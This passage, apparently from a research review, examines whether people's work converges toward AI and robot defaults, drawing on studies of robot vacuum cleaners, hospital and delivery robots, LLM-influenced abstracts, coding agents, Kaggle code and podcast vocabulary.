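Jo and Raghavan measured how much people relied on the assistant by counting the short runs of words in each final text that had first appeared in the assistant's answers and not in the writer's request. In the camera trial, the median writer took 87% of their three-word runs from the assistant when the bonus was for quality, and 67% when it was for originality. This count is useful for studying steamrolling because it measures how close people's work is to the machine's, which the WildChat study did not do.

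The writers who were paid for originality kept using the assistant. In the story trial they spent up to 50% longer composing requests, but the variety of their stories did not increase in proportion. Much of the extra variety seems to have come from their own editing. Most people in both trials asked for at least one complete draft, and the first drafts were on average 43% more similar to one another than the final versions. So people moved away from the machine's default even without a bonus for originality, and further with one.

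More original work scored somewhat lower on technical quality, as judged by an AI model using the same marking scheme. Lower quality does not explain the extra variety, because the difference also appeared among camera pitches with the same score. The people who relied most on the assistant's text reported more experience with AI than the others did. Familiarity may have made them trust it.

The two groups received different instructions as well as different bonuses. One was told to stand out among thousands of entries in a competition, and the other to earn an A in an introductory writing class. The effect may come from the instructions as much as from the money. Paying for originality also made the unaided camera pitches more varied on three of the seven measures, so part of its effect had nothing to do with AI. Each person took part in only one session, so the study doesn't show whether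 they would keep up the extra editing for a year.

Most office work resembles the quality condition more than the competition. The publisher benefits from its own system for filing manuscripts only as far as that system suits its work, not because it differs from the accountants' system. People have more reason to resist a machine's default in trades where being different is valuable, such as advertising or fiction, and may accept it where a competent standard result is enough.

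The table below sets out how each condition is likely to affect adaptation to a machine with fixed behaviour.

| Condition | Direction in which it pushes | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of changing each side | Whichever side is cheaper to change tends to give way. With a mass-produced machine, that is usually the user. | Weak. The reasoning is plausible, but none of these studies measured both costs. |
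| Who may modify the machine | Local control lets people remove what obstructs them. Central control leaves them to adapt, work around the machine or give it up. | Moderate for software that a firm develops itself, from one car maker. Weak for robots. |
| Compulsion | Toward the machine while it lasts, with some loss of trust. | Good for tasks of a few minutes. Weaker for workplaces, where staff often get round the rules. |
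| Available alternatives | Away from the machine, because people can leave it or use something else. | Indirect. Staff turn to unapproved tools, but no experiment here varied the alternatives. |
| Visible advantage | Toward the machine, if people notice the advantage when they use it. | Mixed. Engineers rejected a helpful tool, while people with the robotic arm switched bottles for no visible benefit. |
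| Reward for being different | Away from the machine's default. | Good for short pieces of writing, mainly from the larger trial. Unknown over longer periods. |
| Time since introduction | Early on, either side can change. Later, habit preserves whatever arrangement people have reached. | Moderate. Three organisations showed the pattern, but a later study found continuing change. |

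## Evidence from robots in homes, hospitals, shops and streets

People at home have months to give way to a robot or resist it, compared with a few minutes in the laboratory. They can also move the sofa, keep the robot in one room or stop charging it. Researchers have watched people do all of this since the 2000s, mostly with robot vacuum cleaners, the first household robots to sell in large numbers.

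Their studies describe many ways people accommodate robots, but people can do this without becoming more alike. If one family lifts its cables off the floor and another shuts the robot in the kitchen, both have made changes for the robot, but their homes may be as different as before. If both families lift their cables, their floors become more alike, but each family may go on cleaning in its own way. Steamrolling requires people's own ways of working to move toward the robot's.

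### Six months with a Roomba

In 2007 a team in Atlanta began giving a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, to each of 30 households that had never owned a household robot. *Domestic Robot Ecology* (Sung, Grinter and Christensen, 2010) describes the following six months. The team visited each home once before the robot arrived and planned four more visits. One household dropped out before its last visit, leaving 149 visits in total.

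On the first visit, the adults drew a plan of their home and coloured in where they expected to run the robot. All of them coloured in the whole indoor area. Six months later, a family that had marked all three floors was running the robot only in the busiest rooms, such as the kitchen and the living room. These Roombas could not map a house, so the owners adapted by running the robot in one room at a time. Before each run, they folded up rugs and put wires out of reach. Some made more permanent changes, such as putting a book under a lamp to stop the robot getting stuck on it, or cutting the tassels off a rug.

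In three of the homes, children took over the vacuuming and came to know the maintenance better than their parents did. That did not always last. *Robots in the Wild* (Sung, Christensen and Grinter, 2009), an account of the study's methods, describes household 29, where two girls aged 9 and 12 were in charge of the robot. Two weeks after the robot arrived, the family ticked 10 of the 11 activities on a checklist, but at the last visit they ticked none, not even cleaning. Routines generally took about two months to settle and changed little up to the sixth month, although one household started using its robot regularly only in the fifth, after taking it to a holiday cottage.

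*Living with a Vacuum Cleaning Robot* (Fink, Bauwens and colleagues, 2013) reports a similar six-month study of nine households around Lausanne, Switzerland. By the end, three households had made the robot part of their routine, four used it occasionally, and two had stopped using it. One of the occasional users, a 71-year-old woman, seems to have stopped as well, after about three months. None of the occasional users would have bought a Roomba, though they all wanted to keep the one they had.

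Most of the rearranging happened in the first two weeks. One family bought covers for the cables of its television and games console. A man who lived alone put his coffee table on the sofa before each run, and was still doing it six months later. The 71-year-old woman cleared away stacks of magazines that had stood in her living room for more than two years, because she felt sorry for the robot when it kept bumping into them. But she would not risk her Persian carpets, so she ran the robot only in the kitchen. Fink and colleagues give examples like these but do not say how many homes made such changes. They report that households generally disliked making adjustments, and that people who lived with others found it harder because everyone had to agree.

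People used an ordinary vacuum cleaner in 17% of the cleaning tasks they noted in their diaries before the robot came, and in 8% after six months. The researchers suspect that the study itself prompted some extra vacuuming at the start. Every household had a robot, so there is no way to tell how much of the drop would have happened without one.

The Swiss study mostly counts against convergence. Fink and colleagues found no common strategy for using the robot. They had sorted the households into four types of cleaner, from "spartan" to "manic", but the types did not predict who would use the robot or how. The man who lived alone used to vacuum about once a month, but he ran the robot every day. A family that vacuumed daily tried it a few times and then refused to use it. If that family kept vacuuming every day, both homes were then cleaned daily, one by robot and the other by hand. A researcher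 who counted only cleaning days would conclude that the homes had converged, and might wrongly credit the robot with changing both.

The division of labour stayed much the same too. Women did 69% of the cleaning recorded in the diaries and accounted for 67% of the robot's use. In Atlanta, the robot had drawn more members of some families into cleaning. Around Lausanne, children collected crumbs and put them in the robot's path, but they soon lost interest. Thirteen of the 30 Atlanta households named their robot within two weeks, whereas only one of the nine Swiss households ever did, choosing "Elvis", apparently as a joke. The samples are small, and the two teams used different models of Roomba. Still, people in the two places formed rather different habits around nearly the same machine.

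### Homes and gardens built for robots

Owners in later studies made bigger changes. For *Domestic Robots and the Dream of Automation* (2021), Schneiders, Kanstrup and colleagues talked to people in 24 Danish households about robots that vacuum, mop or mow. Most households had owned theirs for months or years, and three borrowed one for ten days.

All 13 owners of robot mowers had altered their gardens. They sank trampolines into the ground, removed flower beds, or put up fences to keep the mower from driving into a lake. One owner replaced the grass in front of and beside the house with stones and tiles, which removed the last patches that needed an ordinary mower. Indoors, people took out the raised sills between rooms and fitted longer legs to a sofa to clear what its owner called "the magical 10cm threshold". One participant had designed a new house with a robot in mind. Two people who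 had borrowed a robot for the study began checking flats for door sills and small corners, then leased one that suited a robot.

At least four households were unwilling or unable to make such changes. One closed the bathroom door because the robot could get in but not out. Nobody in the study regretted exchanging old work for new. All but one of the households with an indoor robot cleaned their floors much more often than before, and some owners enjoyed maintaining the machine.

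*Interventions and Expectations of Robot Vacuum Cleaner Users Towards Interior Components* (Zengin, 2026) reports similar stories from 16 owners in Turkey, interviewed online during the Covid-19 pandemic. One owner had a carpenter change the legs of a bed. Another broke out the bathroom threshold and later learned that shops sold small ramps for thresholds. A third folded the carpet fringes under and glued them down.

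Several of these owners also planned to check the height and legs of any new furniture before buying it. One owner, whose robot lost its way on a navy-blue carpet, said she would never buy a dark one again. Another liked rag rugs as decoration but would give them up because they tangled in the brush. But one participant told Zengin that although the right furniture made cleaning very easy, she would not redecorate to suit a robot.

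A robot's influence could spread beyond its owner's home through what owners buy. If enough customers avoid fringed carpets, shops may stock fewer of them, which would also change the homes of people without a robot. This is only a possibility, since neither study compared owners' homes with homes that had no robot, and plain carpets and tall sofas may simply be in fashion.

If it did happen, robots would make these homes more alike. As with the three offices' locked cabinets, the homes would be converging on a response to the robot. A tall sofa meets a robot's needs but does not resemble anything a robot does. This convergence therefore falls outside the strict sense of steamrolling, although it fits the looser description by Kuehn and colleagues, in which workflows and culture converge on those that agents dictate.

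Choosing a different brand might not help much. The Danish households owned 21 models of robot between them but made many of the same changes, because any wheeled machine that cleans under furniture needs clearance and a level floor.

Lawns are a little closer to steamrolling in the strict sense. The robot mowers cut the grass several times a week, and one owner reported denser, more even grass with less moss. That describes the robot's work, not the owner's. But people who get used to such a lawn may come to think of it as the proper kind, and a neighbour who mows by hand may start trying to match it. The standard for lawns would then have moved toward what the robot produces, but Schneiders and colleagues did not ask the neighbours about this.

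### A robot that tells stories

A talking robot could change how people talk. In *ELLA*, Antony, Cao and colleagues (2026) lent a storytelling robot to ten children aged four to six for eight days each. Parents chose four words their child did not know and themes the child liked, and a large language model wrote stories that used the words. The robot then asked the child questions about each story, making them easier or harder depending on the child's replies.

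On average, the children used ELLA on 5.9 of the eight days and learned 2.6 of their four words. The study had no comparison group without a robot, and the parents, who had picked the four words, might well have taught some of them anyway.

ELLA often misheard, especially in noisy rooms, because it could not tell one speaker from another. Families adapted to help it understand them. They moved the robot from the living room to a bedroom, and hushed siblings or sent them elsewhere to play. Parents reported that the children slowed down, spoke up and pronounced words more clearly. Several tried to speak in complete sentences, after the researchers had told families that this would help the robot respond. The children's replies were about 0.9 words longer on average in the second half of the stay than in the first.

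In the terms used for the tidying robot, this robot was responsive in adapting its stories to each home but generic in requiring the same kind of speech in all of them. The children's speech moved toward what the robot could handle, which is closer to steamrolling than anything in the vacuum-cleaner studies. This change may also have been good for the children, since their parents and teachers wanted them to talk more.

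Antony and colleagues did not test whether the children came to sound more like one another, and the average length of a reply still ranged from about 2.5 words for one child to 6.3 for another. They also did not record whether the children spoke in the same careful way to people. Eight days is also short enough that a new robot is still exciting, although one boy had already lost interest. He concluded that "she doesn't want to talk to me" after the robot failed to recognise his request for another story.

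### Hospitals and the people who load the robot

The person who buys a household robot usually lives with the results, but hospital managers may choose a robot that other people have to load, unload and clean. *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help* (Siwek and Świetlicka, 2026) summarises a 2008 study by Mutlu and Forlizzi of a hospital delivery robot whose behaviour was fixed. One unit welcomed the robot and another in the same building resented it, depending on how busy the staff were and how much it interrupted them.

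The same robot can also affect occupations differently. Barrett, Oborn and colleagues studied dispensing robots in hospital pharmacies and found that technicians gained scope in their jobs while assistants lost control over theirs. A robot can therefore widen the differences between jobs within a pharmacy. But if every pharmacy that bought the robot divided the work in the same way, the pharmacies would become more alike, so researchers studying convergence have to decide in advance whether they are comparing people or workplaces.

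Some robots hardly change the work. Siwek and Świetlicka describe a seven-month field study of a delivery robot combined with a communication app on a nuclear medicine ward. The robot had no direct effect on how far nurses walked or how stressed they felt. More walks were associated with more stress and a stronger sense of interruption, so it was reasonable to try to reduce nurses' walking.

One possible reason is that such robots need help. In *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (2026), Siwek and Świetlicka simulated a hospital using 33,079 real transport requests from the University Medical Center Freiburg. They had to assume the staffing, the deadlines and what each delivery contained. With two robots, human porters spent 56.4 minutes a day per 100 beds supporting them. Porters' idle time in spells of ten minutes or more, which a hospital might hope robots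 would increase, fell by 11.5 minutes a day per 100 beds, and slightly more deliveries were late.

The later simulation examined when robots ask for help. A program assigned each request to a robot or a porter to keep lateness low, taking the porters' support work into account. But 46% of its robot trips began when no porter was free, compared with 18% when the same share of robots was sent out at random. The researchers then added a rule that a robot could leave only if there were idle workers to serve it. This halved the calls on staff and reduced lateness, mostly because fewer robots went out. Porters working without robots were still the least late on average.

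These results show that a hospital can either have staff rearrange their work around a robot that calls at bad moments or change a rule in the dispatch software. Because the results come from a model, they can't show how nurses or porters would behave. Some hospitals have chosen to have people adapt to the robot, including Danbury Hospital in Connecticut, where a sign by the service lifts reads "Robot Has Priority".

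### Delivery robots in Seoul

People on a public pavement have to deal with robots they never chose. For *Is Robot Labor Labor?*, Cheon and Shin (2026) spent more than 120 hours over two weeks following delivery robots in two districts of Seoul where the robots had operated for at least 18 months. They interviewed staff and owners at 15 businesses and spoke to more than 30 other people who regularly shared the streets with the robots.

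Shop staff had taken on new tasks. A human courier walks in and picks up the order, but a robot waits outside for someone to load it. Staff also had to watch a separate app, enter preparation times and confirm deliveries. If an order was too big for one robot, they split it between two, whereas a courier would have hung the drinks on the handlebars. When one worker was slow to open the robot's lid, the app kept beeping, and then the worker got a phone call.

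Other people also did much to make the robots look independent. Operators in ordinary clothes followed them, drove them to their waiting places in the morning and stepped in when they got stuck. Pedestrians moved aside, and a courier who knew that two robots came past together at lunchtime would move his cart out of their way beforehand.

The robots seldom accommodated people in return, which Cheon and Shin call "robot privilege". If a person stood in the way, a robot would honk or announce that it was making a delivery and ask to be let past, but it went quietly around dogs, boxes and other robots. One robot honked repeatedly at someone handing out leaflets but went silently around a barking dog. So the robots could go around an obstacle at least some of the time, and their makers had relied on people to move instead.

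The shops' new packing routine is perhaps the best candidate for steamrolling in any of these field studies. Different businesses had to fit their work to the same cargo space and alerts. If a café and a salad shop used to hand over their orders in different ways, the robots may have made them more alike. But Cheon and Shin arrived long after the robots did and had no shops without robots for comparison. Couriers and delivery apps may already have made the handover much the same everywhere before the robots came.

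Shops also kept some control. Several switched off robot orders when they were busy, and one owner said he took part for the publicity, not the money. Behaviour on the streets did not become uniform either. Office workers in the business district hurried along looking at their phones, nearly collided with robots and rarely engaged with them. In the more residential district, people stopped to watch, touched the sensors or blocked a robot's path for fun. Pedestrians in both places made room for the robots, but this too is accommodation, since they did not learn to walk like them.

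### Robots that people stop using

A robot that people stop using has little effect on their habits. The failed social robot Jibo is the best-known example, but earlier research had shown signs of the same problem. Sung and colleagues describe trials outside the home in which interest faded quickly. Children were excited by a robot in their classroom but played with it less as the weeks passed. People began to ignore a large robotic guide in a hallway after a few days, and in a three-month trial they forgot about a robot that was out on a task.

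The Atlanta households gave up for different reasons. One man had said at the start that he would rather not use a robot if he had to clear the floor for it. He had to, and he stopped after a few runs. A woman in another home was fond of her Roomba, named it Ricky and wrote to the researchers about it. When it kept breaking down, she accused them of giving her a machine "preprogrammed to fail". She abandoned it after five months, even though she thought it cleaned well.

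People can lose interest in a robot and still keep using it. In the homes that kept the robot in regular use, people stopped showing it to visitors and came to see it as one more cleaning tool. By the second month, one woman in Atlanta didn't keep track of her Roomba any more than her refrigerator. This inattention could strengthen the robot's influence, because people rarely question a routine they no longer notice.

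Abandonment also skews the samples in some studies. Schneiders and colleagues found some of their participants through Facebook groups for robot owners, and Zengin accepted only people who had used a robot for at least six months. Most people who had tried a robot and got rid of it were therefore missing, and the remaining owners were probably those most willing to saw, glue and rearrange. The Swiss and American studies avoided this problem by following every household they started with.

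When some households give up the robot, those that remain can also falsely appear to have converged, but the nine Swiss homes show no sign of this. The two that gave up were at opposite ends of the scale, one spartan and one manic, and the three that adopted the robot included one of each type and one in between. With so few homes, that pattern could easily be due to chance.

Some changes people make for a robot may outlast it. A family that removed a door threshold for its robot vacuum cleaner won't rebuild it after returning the vacuum, and the woman in Lausanne was glad to be rid of her magazines. Her case is poor evidence of lasting influence, though, because she had been thinking of tidying them up before the robot came.

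### How a study could detect convergence

None of these studies measured how much people's practices differed from one another before and after the robot arrived and compared the result with places that had no robot. The closest is an early study by Jodi Forlizzi, which Schneiders and colleagues summarise. Three families received a Roomba and three received an ordinary vacuum cleaner, and by the end two of the Roomba families had got rid of their old vacuum cleaner. Three families in each group can suggest what a robot might do, but they are far too few to show whether homes are growing alike.

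Suppose instead that 80 offices volunteer to try the tidying robot. Researchers first record where each office keeps the same hundred kinds of object. They then choose 40 offices at random to receive the robot, while the other 40 carry on without one. Let $\bar D$ be the average number of kinds on which two offices in the same group disagree. The effect of the robot on convergence is

$$\Delta = \left(\bar D^{\,\text{robot}}_{\text{after}} - \bar D^{\,\text{robot}}_{\text{before}}\right) - \left(\bar D^{\,\text{none}}_{\text{after}} - \bar D^{\,\text{none}}_{\text{before}}\right)$$

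If the average falls from 60 to 45 in the offices with robots and from 60 to 55 in the offices without them, then $\Delta = -15 - (-5) = -10$. Without the second group, a researcher would attribute the whole fall of 15 to the robot, including the 5 that came from something else, such as a trend toward clear desks.

Disagreement could still fall because 40 offices locked up their papers in the same way. The researchers would therefore need to repeat the calculation using each office's distance from the robot's sorting rule. If steamrolling in the strict sense is occurring, this distance should also shrink, and by more than in the offices without a robot.

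Researchers would have to measure the staff's behaviour separately from the robot's, because an office that the robot tidies every night will look like the robot's work each morning whether or not the staff have changed their habits. They could, for example, switch the robot off for a week and ask the staff to put away a box of mixed objects.

A stronger version would give twenty offices a robot that sorts by kind and another twenty a robot that sorts by project. If each group moves toward its own robot's rule, neither a wider trend nor the presence of a machine can easily explain the result. The two groups should also become less alike, which a study of a single type of robot could not show.

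Forty offices make 780 pairs, but the pairs are not independent, because one unusual office affects 39 of them. The researchers could shuffle the labels "robot" and "no robot" among the 80 offices many times, recalculate $\Delta$ each time, and see how often chance alone gives a result as large as the real one.

The Roomba studies suggest waiting at least two months after the robots arrive before measuring their effects, so that the novelty can wear off. Researchers should then repeat the measurement, because convergence can be temporary, as it was in the office model when each robot learned from its own office. The analysis should also keep offices that send their robot back in their randomly assigned groups.

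After a year or two, the researchers could remove the robots from half of the offices that still use them and return some months later. If the publisher's staff have gone back to their piles on the left and right of the desk, they were only putting up with the robot. If they are still filing manuscripts by kind, they have adopted the robot's way of working as their own.

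## Evidence from writing, speech, code and research

Finished writing or code doesn't show whether a person or an AI produced it, which is a problem for studies of both. A report in a chatbot's style could come from someone who pasted in the chatbot's text, someone who edited it, or someone who has absorbed the style and now writes that way unaided.

The evidence covers three cases. In substitution, the machine's output stands in for human work. In editing, a person and a machine both shape the result, whichever goes last. In carry-over, people behave differently even when the machine is absent. Only carry-over shows that the people themselves have changed. Substitution and editing can still produce many similar papers and programs, but the similarity might disappear as soon as people stopped using the machine.

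### The 35% estimate

Kuehn and colleagues offer only one observed case of steamrolling. They report that 35% of computer science abstracts are in a language model's style. They think this matters beyond style and quote Coeckelbergh's remark that language helps create the social world.

In *Is ChatGPT Transforming Academics' Writing Style?*, Geng and Trotta (2024) studied the abstracts of a million papers posted to an online archive between May 2018 and January 2024. They had GPT-3.5 revise thousands of abstracts from before ChatGPT's release and counted how the words changed. In computer science, revision doubled the frequency of "significant" and reduced the frequency of "is" by 14% and "are" by 17%. The real abstracts changed in the same direction. Across all fields, the frequencies of "is" and "are" had been stable for years, but both fell by more than 10% in 2023.

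Suppose a word has frequency $f^*$ without AI, revision changes that frequency by a proportion $r$, and AI has revised a share $\eta$ of the abstracts. The frequency in the archive should then be

$$f = f^*(1 + \eta r)$$

If a word used to appear 10 times in every hundred abstracts, revision doubles its frequency ($r = 1$), and it now appears 13.5 times, then $\eta$ is 0.35. Geng and Trotta combined many words, choosing those that gave the most accurate estimates on test collections with a known share. For the last few months of their data, they estimated about 35% for computer science, between 10% and 20% for astrophysics and condensed matter physics, and much less for mathematics.

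Kuehn and colleagues leave out an assumption behind the 35% figure. It is the share of abstracts that would produce the observed word counts if all of them had been revised by GPT-3.5 with the instruction "revise the following sentences". Heavier rewriting could produce the same counts with fewer abstracts. Geng and Trotta note that, with sufficiently precise instructions, their measure could exceed 100%. *Divergent LLM Adoption and Heterogeneous Convergence Paths in Research Writing* (2025) gives a lower figure, a rise of about 22 percentage points in computer science during 2023, compared with 3.5 in mathematics. Both studies found that computer scientists took up AI much faster than mathematicians, but the exact share is uncertain.

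The word counts cannot distinguish between substitution, editing and carry-over. Geng and Trotta point out that authors may have picked up the style while using a chatbot for something else. But such a sudden change probably came mostly from authors running their text through a chatbot, since habits rarely change that fast across a whole field. The estimate improves on the WildChat study by measuring movement toward the machine's style, but it does not measure how scientists work. Someone who has a chatbot polish a paper's English may have planned and run the experiment exactly as before. Geng and Trotta welcome this help for authors whose first language is not English.

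### Variety as more people use AI

Researchers need to compare many people's work on the same task to see how variety changes as AI spreads. Nguyen, Wen and colleagues did this in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*. One task was to propose scientific hypotheses for odd events, such as stars vanishing one by one, and the other was to write a story of three to five sentences that included three given words.

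Some participants worked alone. Others edited an AI's draft, gave the AI a draft to finish, gave it ideas to write up, or wrote up ideas that it supplied. The researchers used the AI's own answers to represent people who would simply copy them. They collected about 50 answers for each combination of task and way of working, or 2,200 for each part of the study.

They defined collective diversity as the average dissimilarity between two answers drawn at random. Suppose a share $x$ of the population uses the AI. The chance that both answers come from AI users is $x^2$, the chance that neither does is $(1-x)^2$, and the chance of one of each is $2x(1-x)$. The diversity of the whole population is therefore

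$$D(x) = (1-x)^2 D_{\text{human}} + x^2 D_{\text{AI}} + 2x(1-x)M$$

where $D_{\text{human}}$ is the diversity of answers written without AI, $D_{\text{AI}}$ is the diversity of answers written with it, and $M$ is the average dissimilarity between an answer of one sort and an answer of the other.

Suppose $D_{\text{human}} = 1$ and $D_{\text{AI}} = 0.5$, so that AI users are half as varied as everyone else. If $M = 0.9$, diversity falls as soon as adoption begins. It is $0.25 + 0.125 + 0.45$, or about 0.83, at half adoption and 0.5 at full adoption.

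If $M = 1.1$, diversity rises before it falls. At one-fifth adoption, it is $0.64 + 0.02 + 0.352$, or about 1.01, slightly higher than with no AI. The first AI users bring in answers that nobody else would have written, but later users mostly repeat them. Diversity returns to 1 at about 29% adoption, and it too ends at 0.5. In general, diversity rises at first whenever $M$ is greater than $D_{\text{human}}$. A researcher who surveyed a profession early in adoption could therefore find more variety and wrongly conclude that AI was no threat to diversity.

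The formula assumes that people without the AI behave as they did before, so diversity can halve through substitution and editing alone, without anyone changing their habits.

The formula also assumes that AI users are otherwise like everyone else, which may not hold when people choose whether to use AI. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by letting 150 new participants accept or decline the AI's help with the hypotheses. When the AI offered a finished answer to copy, half accepted, and diversity was 0.84 of the level without AI, compared with the formula's prediction of 0.83. The predictions for two other kinds of help were nearly as accurate.

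When everyone used the same model, diversity usually fell as adoption grew, and it fell fastest when people copied the AI's output. Copying also improved quality the most for the least effort, so each user had a good reason to copy. People who used the AI's ideas but wrote the final answer themselves kept far more variety. At full adoption, their hypotheses were more diverse than those of people without AI, and their stories were only slightly less diverse. These participants could also ask for new ideas at any time, which is a more fine-grained interaction than receiving a draft.

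In a second set of conditions, the researchers used five models from different companies and told each to answer as a particular character, such as a crime-novel enthusiast in Washington. When everyone copied the AI's answers, this raised diversity by 0.44 for hypotheses and 0.46 for stories, on a scale where answers written without AI score 1. More than half of the gain came from giving characters to the original model, so a single supplier could achieve much of it. When people wrote their own answers from the AI's ideas, the mix of models and characters made little difference.

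People who sorted the answers by hand agreed with the automatic measure. In a separate check, three judges grouped batches of 20 hypotheses by idea. The human batches formed 7.5 groups on average, the single model's formed fewer than two, and those from a mixture of models formed about seven. But the mixture's variety comes from chance, so people can receive different answers that still don't suit them.

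### Coding agents in place of research teams

In research, a project that gave 73 teams the same data is good evidence of how much people's methods vary without AI. The teams tested whether greater immigration reduces public support for social policy. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, gave the same task to Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Each agent did the whole analysis 20 times, with no memory of earlier attempts, and the researchers compared the results with those of 20 randomly chosen human teams. Nobody worked alongside the agents, so the study tests only what happens when agents replace human researchers.

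Claude Code produced 1,058 statistical models, Codex 359 and the human teams 342. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that Codex matches the methodological diversity of the human teams and that Claude Code exceeds it. This is a fair description of how many models each ran, but it is misleading about how varied Codex's models were.

The researchers recorded which of 174 choices each statistical model made, such as which countries to include and which other influences to control for. For each pair of models they compared, they divided the number of choices found in both by the number found in either. The median overlap was about 45% for the human teams and for Claude Code, but 70% for Codex. Codex used ordinary linear regression in 95% of its attempts and almost never tried logistic regression, a common alternative for yes-or-no outcomes.

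The formula for adoption gives a rough estimate of what would happen if agents replaced half of the teams, though it calls for averages and these figures are medians. Dissimilarity here is the share of choices that two models do not have in common. It is 0.55 between two human teams' models, 0.30 between two Codex models, and 0.55 between a human team's model and a Codex model. Replacing half of the teams with Codex would therefore reduce diversity from 0.55 to about 0.49. Dissimilarity is 0.55 between two Claude Code models and 0.62 between a Claude Code model and a human team's model, so replacing half of the teams with Claude Code would increase diversity to about 0.59. Two agents doing the same job could thus have opposite effects on a field's diversity.

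Both agents also narrowed some choices and widened others. Half of Claude Code's attempts used the same 13 countries as the original study on the question, compared with a quarter of the human teams, and both agents included Eastern Europe less often than people did. But every agent plan compared alternative sources of immigration data, which none of the human plans did. If a whole discipline used these agents for its analyses, everyone would run that check, which most researchers would probably welcome.

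When the researchers told the agents to pick the results that best fitted the hypothesis, the agents' estimates hardly changed, but their conclusions did. Claude Code declared the hypothesis supported in 18 of 20 attempts, up from 2, while Codex went only from 3 to 5. An agent may therefore draw researchers toward its methods while still giving each of them the answer they want, so their conclusions could stay as divided as before.

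### Choices people leave to the machine

Alizadeh and colleagues left every decision to the agents. In ordinary work, people make some choices themselves and leave others to the machine, and this division affects what converges. The best evidence comes from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026), which covers 61,565 public submissions to 285 Kaggle contests from 2019 to mid-2026. Kaggle is a site where people compete to build the best machine learning program for a given problem.

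Burtch first looks at how programmers choose a random seed, a number that starts a program's random number generator so that anyone who runs the program again gets the same result. Programmers generally don't care which number they use, but many already liked 42, a joke from Douglas Adams's comic novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, about 42% of submissions that set a seed used 42 at least once, and the share was growing by 0.3 percentage points a month. Afterwards it grew by about 1.2 points a month, reaching 91.9% by May 2026. The share also passed 70% in a sample of machine learning code from the code-sharing site GitHub.

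To find out whether whole programs had become more alike, Burtch compared submissions to the same contest in two ways. One measure compares the code as text, using the names and symbols that programs share. The other uses an embedding model, which gives each program a position based on what it appears to do. A test with 25 made-up programs confirmed that the measures capture different things, since programs that took the same approach with different variable names were far apart as text (0.75) but very close in approach (0.03). Burtch also removed comments and hid the seeds so that the popularity of 42 as a seed could not affect the result.

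Before ChatGPT, the average textual distance between submissions was steady at about 0.78. It then fell by 0.0017 a month, or roughly 0.07 over three and a half years. The trend in distance between approaches did not change significantly. The text converged most in variable names, software library names, and routine steps such as loading and plotting data. Calls to machine learning algorithms, which are central to how a program solves the problem, did not converge significantly.

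The pattern also appeared among people who had been competing since before ChatGPT, so new contestants who relied heavily on AI alone don't explain it. Burtch then trained a program to recognise comments written by AI. After adjusting for differences between contestants and contests, submissions with the most AI-like comments were 12.5 percentage points more likely to use 42 than submissions with the least AI-like comments.

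The evidence that approaches stayed diverse is weaker than the evidence that wording converged. Contests with more signs of AI use had more similar text and slightly more similar approaches, though the difference in approach was about half as large. The confidence interval for the main estimate also includes a fall in approach diversity of 0.0021 a month, which would be faster than the fall Burtch estimated for wording.

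Burtch suggests that people specify some choices, which stay diverse, and leave the rest to the model, which makes them converge. A contestant may ask for a particular algorithm but say nothing about the seed or how to load the data, so the assistant uses its defaults for these. The accountants' tidying robot takes no instructions about where things go, so it makes all of those choices itself. If they could tell it to keep each client's papers together but forgot to mention labels, they would keep their own filing system but get the same labels as everyone else.

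What people specify can also change. People who just want a bug fixed, or who think the assistant knows better, may leave the whole method to it. As agents take on larger tasks, people may delegate more of the choices that have so far stayed diverse. Kaggle contestants also have a strong reason to stand out, as did the writers who competed for originality bonuses in Jo and Raghavan's experiments. Burtch expects more convergence in routine programming, where nobody gains by being different.

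Similar code may carry a risk for all contestants. They see their scores on public test data while a contest is open, but their scores on hidden data decide the winner. In contests where public submissions were more alike, scores tended to drop further on the hidden data, even among teams that had published no code. The link was strongest for the largest drops, and a typical contest with similar submissions had no larger a drop than other contests. Most of the differences in similarity come from the nature of the contests, so the result does not show that AI caused the drops.

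*What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) fits the idea that delegated choices converge, with some complications. The researchers passed stories along a chain of planning, drafting, and two rounds of review and revision. All-AI chains produced more creative but less diverse stories than all-human chains. The researchers then put people in charge of one part of an otherwise automated chain. Human planning kept the stories as creative as the AI's and made them more diverse, and the added diversity lasted through all the AI's later work. Human revision also increased diversity but made the stories less creative. Human drafting and reviewing made less difference.

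In the chain, AI agents revised the human drafts twice, so people did not write the final version. This may explain why human drafting had only a weak effect, while Nguyen and colleagues found greater variety when people wrote the final answer. A plan may survive revision better than wording because the AI tended to keep and elaborate on the material it received.

Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, had a model rewrite 1,375 existing student essays under three different instructions. Variance in how the essays held together fell by 70% to 78%, while their range of perspectives became more varied. When the instruction asked for specific improvements, including counterarguments, the depth of argument also varied more than in the originals. A single instruction can therefore make texts more alike in one feature and less alike in another. No students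 took part, so the study can't show any change in how students think.

### Words that stay with people

Speech is a better place to look for carry-over, because people rarely use a chatbot to choose their words during a conversation. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) looked in podcasts for words that ChatGPT uses especially often, and they have since extended the work to April 2026. To identify these words, they had AI models edit texts from before ChatGPT, and "delve" ranked at or near the top. They then searched 824,634 podcast episodes, using a program that screened out scripted speech with about 90% accuracy.

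Researchers estimated how often podcasters would have said "delve" without ChatGPT by combining usage data for other words that had followed a similar path before its release and that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" rose to about 44% above this estimate between 13 and 18 months after the release. It rose by about 30% in education and business podcasts, though the result for education was not quite statistically significant, and it did not rise in sports podcasts. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common, 13 of them clearly so. The words that ChatGPT avoids did not become rarer.

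Use of "delve" fell from mid-2024, to 15% below the level expected without ChatGPT in science and technology podcasts and 35% below in a sample covering all subjects. Use of other words ChatGPT favours, such as "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", stayed elevated. The decline began as news reports and social media were making "delve" known as a sign of AI writing, and Yakura and colleagues suggest that speakers started avoiding it to sound authentic. If so, people overcorrected after first adopting the word from ChatGPT.

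The fall may also have happened because OpenAI's later models dropped the word. When editing text, they now use it less than people do. Some speakers may have picked up "delve" from the models and then stopped using it when the models did. A fall in written papers is even harder to interpret. Authors may have deleted "delve" because it looked like AI, or the newer models that polish their abstracts may have stopped adding it.

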